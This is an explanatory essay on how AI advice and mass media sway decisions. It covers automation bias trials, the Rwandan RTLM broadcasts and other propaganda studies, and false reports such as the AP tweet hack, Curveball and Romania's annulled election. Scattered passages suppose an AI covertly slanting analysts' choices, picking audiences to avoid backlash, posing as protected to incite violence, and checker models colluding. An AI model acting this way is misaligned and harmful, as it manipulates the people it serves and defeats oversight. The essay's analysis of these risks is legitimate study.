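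Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. Because that average includes the three cases without planted errors, the drop on the affected cases was probably larger.

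Military cadets did better on a simpler task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets gave an answer, received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0% for 702 young people from the general public. The AI was right in many of those trials, but when it was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

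Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of the trials. This is evidence against automatic deference, since an adviser that is right but ignored has little power. But the participants had committed to an answer before seeing the advice and could check the advice against a picture, advantages that a minister reading an AI's summary of a long report doesn't have.

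#### When there is no right answer

Many decisions in government and research are matters of judgement that no picture can settle. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study for Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts data from an invented farming cooperative and asked them to recommend, with help from an AI agent, whether to expand or end an advisory service for farmers. The analysts faced four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

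The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Afterwards, more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

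The agent's direct arguments for expanding or ending the service had a less clear effect. They moved recommendations by 17 percentage points, which could be chance with so few analysts. However, the agent's randomly assigned preferences together correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. A slant in early technical choices may therefore help decide a policy without anyone having to argue for it or the AI having to lie.

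Following the agent was reasonable, since both options were defensible and it improved the work in other ways. Serious flaws appeared in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). This makes the influence hard to resist, because an analyst who stopped using the agent to avoid its slant would make more mistakes.

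Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the task had low stakes and little to do with anyone's values, and suspects that people are harder to influence when they care about the outcome. Five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro's *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say “I don't know”* (2026), give this some support. The experiments used difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the AI available, participants almost stopped admitting they did not know. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Paying them for accuracy and penalising mistakes made them follow the advice less, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI.

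### Second opinions and warnings

Checks by other AI models can reduce the harm. In a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT advice that contained deliberate errors in three of them. Some doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally was and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from the judgements of three different models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the advice. The method depends on the other models not sharing the error, and it would fail if they colluded.

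Warning people that an AI is biased has a more limited effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change that belief in a three-round conversation. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among participants who first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a leading politician from that party.

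Nearly three-quarters of the effect remained when a warning directly challenged the AI's neutrality. Warned participants wrote more and argued back more. The warning reduced complete reversals more sharply. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% of those without a warning gave it up entirely, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest warning.

The AI in this experiment was instructed to be truthful, so the warning left people further from the expert view. The experiment did not test whether suspicion would protect them equally well from an AI that lied. The warning also reduced support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy, by 0.24 SD. A reputation for partisanship might therefore limit an AI's influence because officials would find it politically awkward to consult, even if it still persuaded those who did.

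## Broadcasting, voting and mass violence

A chatbot talks to each person separately, whereas a radio or television station gives the same message to a whole district at once, and its audience knows that their neighbours are probably hearing it too. Researchers have found much larger effects for some broadcasts than for online campaigns in media where many sources compete for attention. In the most serious case, one radio station in Rwanda may have drawn tens of thousands of people into the 1994 genocide.

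### Hills as a natural experiment

Comparing a station's listeners with non-listeners would be misleading, because people choose stations that suit their views. Comparing areas near a transmitter with distant ones has a similar problem, since owners tend to put transmitters where they expect a friendly audience.

Researchers can get around this problem in hilly country, where a hill between the transmitter and the receiver weakens the signal. One village may get clear reception while another at the same distance gets none, and the hill has no obvious connection with the villagers' politics. Among villages in the same district, at similar altitudes and distances from the transmitter, the remaining differences in reception are close to random. If behaviour differs with reception, the broadcasts are the most likely cause.

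Some people with good reception never tune in, so this method measures the effect of potential exposure.

### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), founded by extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority, began broadcasting in July 1993 and quickly became the country's most popular station. Rebels from the Tutsi minority, about 10% of the population, had invaded the country in 1990. On 6 April 1994, attackers shot down the plane carrying the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Hutu extremists took over the government within days, and the army, militias and ordinary civilians began killing Tutsi across the country. By the time the rebels won in July, at least 500,000 Tutsi were dead.

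RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches, presented the killing as self-defence and made clear that the new government would not punish anyone for it. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated the station's effect on violence in 1,065 villages. It used engineers' software to predict the share of each village's area that could receive the station's two transmitters. It measured violence by the number of people later prosecuted for it in local courts, known as gacaca courts. There were about 77,000 prosecutions for organised violence, mostly by militias, and about 433,000 for violence by ordinary civilians.

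The main calculation has this form:

log(prosecutions) = β × reception + controls + commune effect + error

Reception runs from 0, when no part of the village could receive RTLM, to 1, when all of it could. The controls include the village's distance from the transmitter, its altitude and how hilly it is. A commune is the district above a village, and the commune effect limits comparisons to villages in the same commune. The estimate of β was about 0.5, which means full reception raised prosecutions by 62% to 69% compared with no reception.

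Few villages had close to full reception. A more typical increase in reception, one standard deviation or about 23 percentage points of a village's area, raised prosecutions by 12% to 13%.

To check this result, Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether RTLM reception predicted other village characteristics in the data. It predicted none of them, which is consistent with reception being close to random. He also found that reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less inflammatory state station, had no detectable effect on prosecutions, so the content of RTLM's broadcasts seems to have mattered, rather than access to a radio signal.

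#### Effects on neighbouring villages

Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours could receive RTLM. This spillover reached about 10 kilometres, but there was none for violence by ordinary civilians. Per person with reception, the effect on a neighbouring village was about a fifth of the effect on the person's own village. But about 97,000 people lived within 10 kilometres of the average village, compared with 4,850 in the village itself, so the total spillover was larger than the direct effect.

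Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 29% of militia violence to the station, or about 22,000 prosecutions. Roughly 16,000 of these came through spillovers from other villages and 6,000 through reception in the village itself. The paper also attributes 6.5% of the violence by ordinary civilians to the station, which brings the total to about 51,000 perpetrators, or 9.9% of all those prosecuted.

The spillover estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at about a quarter of the central value. The total also counts prosecutions, not deaths. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, an assumption Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative, RTLM would have caused about 50,000 deaths.

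### How a broadcast coordinates people

RTLM may have convinced some listeners that Tutsi were dangerous. It could also have influenced what people did without changing their opinions, by changing what they expected others to do. Yanagizawa's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2009), an early draft of the study, models the broadcast as a public signal about the value of violence.

Suppose 100 men would each join an attack only if they expected at least 50 others to come, because a smaller group would be in danger. If a messenger tells each man privately that the government wants the attack, every man may believe it and still stay home, because he doesn't know what the others have heard. If the same announcement comes over a radio station that everyone listens to, each man knows the other 99 have heard it and can expect many of them to come. All of them may then join, even though none has changed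 his view of the victims.

The Rwandan data give this idea some support. Where only a small part of a village could receive RTLM, militia violence was no higher than where nobody could. It rose sharply above a critical level of reception, as one would expect if people were waiting until enough others would act. Violence by ordinary civilians showed no such threshold. But the confidence intervals are wide, and Yanagizawa-Drott accepts that other explanations are possible.

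The broadcasts also threatened Hutu who refused to take part, describing them as accomplices of the enemy. The army and militias killed thousands of moderate Hutu, so listeners who joined in may have done so out of fear rather than conviction.

Even if a million people had the same private conversation with an AI, it would not coordinate them in this way unless the AI also told each of them what the others had heard and they believed it. A public post that everyone can see being shared is closer to a broadcast.

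### Objections to the Rwandan estimate

The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio drove the genocide. His *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* reports a 2002 survey of a random sample of 210 perpetrators in 15 prisons, all of whom had confessed. About 85% of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part in the attacks, and nobody named it as their main reason. Most said someone had recruited them face to face. Local leaders and violent young men went from house to house, or to bars and markets, collecting other men.

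The timing also counts against the view that RTLM set off most of the killing. Most of the murders happened before early May, while most of the extreme broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. But the record is thin, since only four of the 34 surviving transcripts that Straus analysed are known to come from the worst month.

These findings conflict less with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate than they appear to. If 85% said radio had not led them to attack, 15% said it had, which is more than the estimate's 10% of perpetrators. A man recruited by his neighbour would also name the neighbour, even if the neighbour had been acting on a broadcast. Straus found that the perpetrators who said radio had incited them were more likely to have been leaders and had committed more violence. They may have been the most violent even without radio, but the pattern is consistent with RTLM influencing a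 few people who then recruited many.

Straus argues more broadly that the genocide happened because of a civil war, a state that could mobilise people in every village and a long history of dividing them by ethnicity. In this account, radio mattered because it showed who held power and strengthened local extremists. In 2019, five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's study, Straus still held in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* that radio's effects were marginal and conditional.

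Comparing villages cannot refute this argument, as a contributor to Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* pointed out about the early draft. Every village in the data was in the same country during the same war, under a government that wanted the killing. The estimate therefore describes what RTLM added to a genocide the state was already organising. It does not show that a radio station could start one in a peaceful country.

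#### Reception and listening

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, questions whether reception in a village shows how much its people listened. About 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio, but software predicted that only about 20% of the population had reception. Men in Zambia and Kenya often carried radios to the fields. Rwandans may have done the same, and most of their farmland is on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. People also listened in groups and passed on what they heard. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then climbed down and told people the news.

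If such errors were random, they would normally make an effect look smaller than it was, so they would not explain why Yanagizawa-Drott found one. Systematic errors could exaggerate the effect. Danning suggests that the shape of the hills may have influenced both where people built their houses and where the signal reached.

Danning also tested whether reception helps predict the number of prosecutions in villages that were not used to fit the model, and found that it does not. This test could easily miss a rise of 12% or 13%, because the differences between villages are much larger. But the result is still a reason for doubt. So is Nyseth Brehm's 2017 reanalysis of the same data, which Danning cites. It compared whole communes instead of villages and found no significant link between reception and the level of killing.

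In the most recent study, *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) examined when the violence began separately from how many people took part. They found that violence was more likely to start immediately in areas with RTLM coverage. They found no significant association between coverage and levels of participation, using measures of both that they consider more accurate than those in earlier studies. They suggest that the broadcasts helped create the critical mass of people who started the killing in each place.

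A non-significant result does not prove that RTLM had no effect on participation, but it makes the figure of 51,000 much less secure. Even the finding about timing has some evidence against it. Straus compared the dates when violence began with four possible maps of RTLM's range, and none matched well. But those maps were guesses, whereas Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues had new coverage data.

An earlier start could still have led to more deaths. In some areas moderate Hutu leaders held off the violence for a time, and a delay may have given people a chance to escape.

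### What armed men did in the villages

The government also sent soldiers and militiamen around the country to promote the killing. To measure their effect, Rogall (2015), in *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide*, used rain as Yanagizawa-Drott had used hills. The armed men travelled by car and truck, and heavy rain turned the dirt tracks off the main roads into mud. Fewer of the men therefore reached villages at the end of long, wet tracks, for reasons unrelated to the villagers' willingness to kill. Rogall controlled for the usual rainfall at that time of year, so that the comparison relied only on how rainfall in 1994 differed from normal.

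A 1% increase in the number of armed men in a village led to about 1.3% more civilian perpetrators. The courts prosecuted about 5.6 civilians for every member of an armed group, so each extra armed man corresponds to about 7.3 extra civilian perpetrators (5.6 × 1.3). The published version of the study, whose abstract appears in Rogall's *Data and Code* (2021), has the same figure.

About 50,000 men travelled this way. If each had the same effect, they brought in about 365,000 of the 430,000 civilian perpetrators. Rogall estimates that the men who travelled were responsible, directly or indirectly, for at least 83% of the deaths.

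That is about eight times the share of the violence that Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to RTLM. The two shares can overlap, since a militia leader might have heard a broadcast and then driven to the next village to recruit people. Both estimates rely on the same court records, which may count one person several times if he killed in several places. But the gap is so large that moderate errors in either study would not close it.

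Rogall also tested whether radio could have replaced the armed men. If the men had mainly brought news of the genocide, they should have made less difference where many Hutu owned radios and already knew about it. They seem to have made at least as much difference there, and Rogall concludes that propaganda could not have made up for their absence. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because the margin of error allows for a considerably smaller effect in places with many radios.

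In most villages, the armed men gave orders, organised the attacks and showed civilians how to kill, without having to force them to take part. They seem to have needed force only in villages with many marriages between Hutu and Tutsi, about 9% of the total. The American Economic Association's *Mobilizing the masses to murder* (2021) notes that villagers could probably have overwhelmed the armed men by resisting. A villager who wanted to resist would have needed to know that others would too.

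An AI could send the same orders by telephone or text message. Neither study shows how many people would obey those orders if no person backed them.

### Television and votes in Ukraine and Russia

Broadcasts can also change how people vote, which is a much smaller act than violence. Ukraine held presidential and parliamentary elections in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea and backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Russian television signals from across the border reached some Ukrainian towns and villages but not others nearby, depending on the terrain.

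Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, compared these places and found that Russian television substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian candidates and parties. Their survey indicates that it changed attitudes rather than only getting existing supporters to vote. The effect is much clearer than what researchers have found for Russia's social media campaign in the United States, even though the channels were openly biased.

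The average combines opposite reactions. People who had supported pro-Russian candidates in the past moved further towards Russia, while those who already disliked Russia either did not change or moved away from it. Overall support for pro-Russian candidates rose because most people in the border area had long favoured them. In western Ukraine, where few people did, the same programmes might have had no effect or even helped the other side.

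A television channel can also take votes away from its own country's government. In 1999 NTV was the only national television channel in Russia independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) estimates that NTV reduced the governing party's vote share by 8.9 percentage points. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's earlier figure for NTV was only 2.2 points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Either figure would be very large for an online campaign in an American presidential election.

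### Radio in Germany before and after 1933

German radio provides an unusual test of broadcasting's influence because control of the stations changed hands while the audience stayed the same. Between 1930 and early 1933, political news on the radio had an anti-Nazi slant. Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues, in an early version of *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, found that the Nazis won a significantly smaller share of the vote in places with better access to radio. This disadvantage disappeared within one month of the Nazis taking control of the stations.

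The later version, *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015), also covers the dictatorship. Radio helped the Nazis recruit party members and led ordinary citizens to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. These effects were strongest where antisemitism had historically been high, but the propaganda reduced such behaviour where antisemitism had been low.

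The change in 1933 was fast because the Nazis took over a radio network that already had millions of listeners. A troll farm, by contrast, has to win its followers one at a time. An AI assistant with many users is more like the radio network in already having an audience, although few of its conversations touch on politics.

By the election of March 1933, the Nazis were in government and their supporters were attacking and arresting opponents, so the election was not a clean test of words alone. Comparing places with better and worse radio reception controls for violence that was the same everywhere, but the broadcasts still came from a party that people had reason to fear.

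### When broadcasts have large effects

Broadcasts seem to work better when people have few other sources to check them against. In Rwanda, RTLM's effect on violence was about half as large in areas where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was one standard deviation, or 6 percentage points, higher. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that people who could read had access to newspapers with less extreme views. Newspapers may not be the whole reason, because education goes with many other advantages and the calculation accounts for only some of them. In American users' social media feeds in 2016, by contrast, posts from national news media far outnumbered those from the Russian troll farm.

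The audience's existing views matter at least as much. In both Ukraine and Germany, the same broadcasts moved some people in the intended direction and others away from it. In experiments where chatbots asked people to sign petitions, the chatbots mostly mobilised people who already agreed. An AI that could choose its audience would have an advantage over a radio transmitter, because it could leave out people likely to react against the message.

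An AI would find it harder to supply the armed backing that RTLM had. The station told its listeners that they could kill and steal without punishment, and that refusing was dangerous. Both claims were credible because the people who controlled the army and the militias were making them true. A station without such allies could have broadcast the same claims, but listeners would soon have learned that the police still arrested people for murder.

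Broadcasters without this support have a mixed record. In studies included in Danning's review of the research, Gagliarducci and colleagues found that BBC reception was associated with the level of resistance activity in Italy late in the Second World War, and Crabtree and colleagues found no link between access to West German television and protests in East Germany. The Italian resistance was fighting alongside Allied armies already in the country, while East Germans who protested faced a state that still controlled the police. Given the Rwandan evidence, one would expect this to explain the different results, but two cases cannot show that it does.

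RTLM also stayed on the air because nobody stopped it. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam its signal. The US Department of Defense estimated that jamming would cost about $4 million, and American officials decided against it, partly out of concern for Rwanda's sovereignty and for free speech. An AI calling openly for violence could not count on the same restraint. It would need people in power to protect it, or it would have to make its listeners believe it had that protection for long enough to get them to act.

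## False reports that reach markets, courts and governments

A false report can sometimes have an effect without a mass audience, if it reaches one person with the power to move money, close a border or cancel an election. RTLM, by contrast, needed a mass audience and the backing of an army. Planted stories also need an audience, and they change public discussion over weeks.

A false report has high leverage when its reader must decide before anyone can check the facts and the decision is hard to reverse. With more time, someone may expose the lie with a phone call. If the decision is easy to reverse, its effects may last only until the lie is discovered.

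A false report can make people act even if they don't believe it. Suppose a trader who holds $1 million of shares sees news of a terrorist attack. If the news is true, waiting five minutes to check it will cost $50,000. If it is false, selling at once and buying back later will cost $8,000. Selling is the better choice if p × 50,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 8,000, where p is the probability that the news is true. This holds for any p above about 14%, so the trader can think the story is probably false and still be right to sell. A soldier ordered to surrender is in the opposite position, because checking the order usually does little harm and surrendering by mistake could lead to captivity or death.

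### A hacked news account and a fake photograph

At 1:07 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, a tweet from the Associated Press (AP) news agency's account reported that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured, according to KQED. Hackers had taken over the account after repeatedly sending phishing messages to trick AP reporters into giving up their passwords, according to ASIS's *Hack of AP Twitter Account* (2013).

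Foxman and Phillips reported that by 1:10 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had dropped 0.8%, from about 1,576 to nearly 1,563. Oil prices and US government bond yields fell too. At 1:12 the Associated Press (2013) announced that the tweet was false, and prices quickly recovered.

Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* gives the best-known figure for the damage, the $136.5 billion that the S&P 500 briefly lost. That figure counts the fall in price on every share in the index, most of which nobody sold. An investor who sold $10,000 of shares at the bottom and bought them back after the recovery lost about $80, and whoever bought those shares at the bottom gained the same amount.

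Computers probably did much of the selling. In *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (Gambini, 2015), Tero Karppi, a researcher at the University at Buffalo, attributes the crash to algorithms that look for news online and trade on it. A program that reacts to words like "explosions" and "White House" lacks the vigilance that Mercier describes in people. But the main evidence for this explanation is the speed of the fall, and human traders can also sell within three minutes.

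A fake photograph had a smaller effect ten years later. On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter users shared an image, apparently made with AI, of black smoke beside a building supposed to be the Pentagon. The Russian state outlet RT repeated the story and then deleted its tweet. The Pentagon's security agency and the local fire department issued a joint denial, which Michigan Public (2023) quotes.

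Estimates of the market's reaction vary with the starting point. The S&P 500 went from a gain of 0.02% to a loss of 0.15% in three minutes, according to Punching Up (2023), a journalism site at the University of Sheffield. An AFP report in the Deccan Herald puts the fall at 0.29% from the previous Friday's close and says the dip lasted ten minutes. These falls are between a fifth and just over a third the size of the 2013 fall. Snopes, a fact-checking site, says only that the image may have caused the dip, since prices move by such amounts for many reasons.

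The most obvious explanation is that the sources differed in credibility. The 2013 tweet was a single sentence with no picture, but it came from an account that traders had good reason to trust. The 2023 image looked like evidence, but it came from accounts with much less authority. An injured president is also worse news than smoke near an office building, and traders in 2023 may have remembered the earlier hoax. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered.

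The Pentagon image is still a useful example of communication alone, because spreading it required no hacking. In both cases, traders already had a motive to act, since they want to sell before everyone else does.

### Qatar's forged statements and Zelenskyy's forged surrender

Early on 24 May 2017, hackers posted invented remarks by Qatar's ruler, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, on the website and Twitter account of the Qatar News Agency. The remarks praised Iran and described good relations with Israel, both of which were likely to anger Qatar's Arab neighbours, who regarded Iran as a rival and accused Qatar of being too close to it.

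The Qatari government immediately said that the agency had been hacked, according to *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (Government Communications Office, 2018). The agency removed the article. But on 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic and trade ties with Qatar, beginning a blockade that lasted until January 2021.

The false report was therefore denied very quickly, but the blockade that apparently resulted from it lasted more than three and a half years. This was not a case where a decision had to be made before the report could be verified. The four governments had twelve days between the denial and the blockade, which was plenty of time to check whether the remarks were real.

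A likelier explanation is that they did not need to know. The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval* reports that US intelligence officials told the *Washington Post* that the UAE had arranged the hack, and that senior members of its government had discussed the plan on 23 May. If this is true, at least one of the blockading governments knew the remarks were fake because it had ordered them. Middle East Eye's *Qatar says UAE source of hacking that sparked Gulf row* notes that the UAE denied this and that an earlier CNN report had blamed Russian hackers.

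The four countries had long accused Qatar of supporting extremists, and three of them had withdrawn their ambassadors in 2014 without a forged statement to prompt them. Qatar's government calls the fake remarks a pretext. The remarks may have affected the timing of the blockade or made it easier to defend at home, but the episode is weak evidence that a forgery can turn friendly governments against each other.

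On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers placed a deepfake video of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. For about a minute, the fake Zelenskyy told Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Tech Policy Press' *Purported Deepfake of Ukrainian President Zelensky Aired on Television Station Website* (2022) reports that the hackers also put false text at the bottom of the channel's live broadcast.

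The channel announced the hack, and Zelenskyy publicly dismissed the video as childish. There is no record of any unit surrendering because of it. The forgery was crude, and its voice did not match Zelenskyy's. Ukrainian officials had also been warning of such fakes for weeks (Michigan Public, 2022), so viewers were ready to doubt it.

*Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams 'childish' viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022) reports experts' warnings that later fakes will be better. They were right about the technology, but even a perfect video of Zelenskyy telling his soldiers to surrender would have faced most of the same obstacles. Soldiers take orders from their commanders, so a unit that saw the video could have checked with its headquarters. Zelenskyy was alive, free and able to respond the same day. Most of the soldiers were also defending their own country and did not want to surrender. A convincing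 fake would be more dangerous to a surrounded unit that had lost contact with its headquarters and was already considering surrender.

Both operations required hacking, and the victims quickly exposed both fakes. The clearest difference is that Qatar's neighbours already had a reason to do what the forgery encouraged.

### Curveball and the invasion of Iraq

An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball achieved more with words alone. After defecting to Germany, he told the country's intelligence service that Iraq had built mobile laboratories to make biological weapons. In 2011, he publicly admitted that he had made this up. He had only answered questions, without hacking anything, forging a document or holding an official position.

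The claim gained authority as it moved between agencies, as a laundered story does. German officials passed it to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001. The CIA never had access to him in this period, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, which describes the findings of a commission appointed by President George W. Bush.

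American intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. Their formal estimate in October 2002 stated that it had them, and the commission found that this conclusion relied mainly on Curveball. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council. Both the commission and the Senate's intelligence committee found that Powell's claim also relied mainly on Curveball, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003.

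The US had years to check Curveball's claims before this decision, but it lacked the means for most of that time because UN weapons inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 and the CIA could not question him. Doubts about Curveball emerged in late 2002. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, said in a statement published by the Federation of American Scientists that he had not known of them before Powell's speech and would have removed the material if he had. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq by the time of the speech, but the invasion, which could not be undone, began before they could finish their work.

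According to the Arms Control Association, the commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It partly blamed analysts for accepting evidence that fitted what they already believed.

#### Did leaders want the conclusion already?

Many critics think that the Bush administration had decided to remove Saddam Hussein and was looking for reasons, and that this inquiry therefore missed the main cause. The commission could not settle the matter because, its members wrote, they had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* highlights that statement.

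Other evidence partly supports the critics. McLaughlin said that officials outside the CIA had added a lot of material to Powell's draft speech, and that the agency and Powell's staff spent much of their time removing what they thought unreliable. After the invasion, American officials presented two captured trucks as the mobile laboratories. According to Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, a timeline by critics of the war, officials kept saying so for eight months after weapons experts had concluded that the trucks made hydrogen for weather balloons.

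But leaders who want a conclusion can still be deceived. In the October 2002 estimate, intelligence agencies told leaders that Iraq had biological weapons, and in 2008 the Senate committee found that the administration's statements about mobile laboratories had matched the intelligence it received. The public and Congress heard these claims too. The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a ‘Curveball’*, an opinion article strongly critical of Bush, argues that Curveball's inventions helped persuade Americans to support the war. Congress authorised the war less than two weeks after the agencies finished their estimate.

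The invasion might well have gone ahead without Curveball, since the government's case also included alleged chemical and nuclear weapons. More likely, he made it easier to justify a war that leaders already favoured. Intelligence agencies hear from many fabricators, and Curveball is famous because his story got past their checks.

An AI that could only talk would be more like Curveball than like the hackers who took over the AP's account. It would benefit, as he did, from a shortage of other sources and an audience that hoped the claim was true. It would also need someone to vouch for it, as the agencies did for Curveball without verifying his story.

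### Romania's annulled election

In 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in response to a suspected influence campaign. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, won the first round on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote. The court upheld the result on 2 December, but two days later the president released intelligence files alleging illegal interference in Georgescu's favour (Verfassungsblog, 2024). On 6 December, two days before the run-off was due, the court unanimously annulled the entire election (Constitutional Court of Romania, 2024).

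#### What the files alleged

The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 were created as early as 2016 and had done little until 11 November. Organisers used Telegram to tell supporters which videos, hashtags and emojis to post. The note also states that a Romanian businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, paid $381,000 in a month to TikTok users who were promoting Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending.

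The same note contains much smaller numbers from TikTok. The company found 1,183 accounts that used a Georgescu hashtag in all their videos. Of these, 76 existed only to promote him, and TikTok linked the rest to real people posting voluntarily. Another 83 accounts had used a distinctive string of emojis with his name. Together they had left 2,912 comments, 23% of which came from Georgescu's official account.

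Another part of the campaign used paid influencers. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* identifies about 130 TikTok accounts whose owners described the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone. Comments under the videos, some apparently from fake accounts, then named Georgescu. Most of the influencers did not know whom they were promoting. The ministry compared the method to a Russian campaign in Ukraine before the invasion. But it found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to the day of the vote, and views jumped to hundreds of millions afterwards, when people wanted to know who Georgescu was.

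The files also described cyberattacks, but the attackers got into only a mapping server linked to the electoral register, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate*. The TikTok campaign needed money and organisation but did not depend on hacking.

#### What investigators found later

Within weeks, the investigative outlet Snoop.ro reported that the centre-right National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's opponents, had paid for the influencer campaign. Euronews (2024) reports that the campaign's videos had 2.4 million views. The party's contractor denied promoting Georgescu and said that somebody else had changed its hashtag on the platform that recruited the influencers, according to Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*. If that is true, the campaign helped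 Georgescu without the knowledge of those who paid for it.

The evidence on fake accounts is also mixed. On 7 December TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign, according to the US House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a partisan report by Republican staff who oppose European regulation of online speech. But Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that TikTok later disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts, dated to the same month, that had used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR. That number is close to the one in the intelligence file, but the similarity does not establish that the two networks were the same, or that Russia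 controlled either.

In September 2025 Romania's general prosecutor, Alex Florența, said that Russia had influenced the 2024 presidential election through bots, troll farms and four companies with clear Russian links (Romania Insider, *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says*, 2025). President Nicușor Dan, who won the repeated election in May 2025, called this consistent evidence of substantial influence. In November 2026, however, Dan said that the election was annulled because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, *Nicușor Dan*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because Russia could have interfered even if the court annulled the election on other legal grounds.

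#### The campaign's effect and the court's

Nobody has measured how many votes the campaign won. Dan's office argues that the campaign clearly affected the result because Georgescu went from 3% in the polls to 23% of the vote in two weeks (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*). But that rise also includes the effects of everything else that happened in those weeks, and any supporters the polls had missed. The last polls cited by the intelligence service already had Georgescu at 10.6%.

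In the official results, Georgescu finished 3.8 percentage points ahead of the candidate in third place, a lead of about 350,000 votes. If the voters the campaign won for him would otherwise have stayed at home, it needed at least that many to put him in the run-off. If each of the influencers' 2.4 million views had come from a different voter, about one in seven of those voters would have had to vote for Georgescu because of a video. That is a high rate for a short video that did not name him, though the other parts of the campaign could have added votes.

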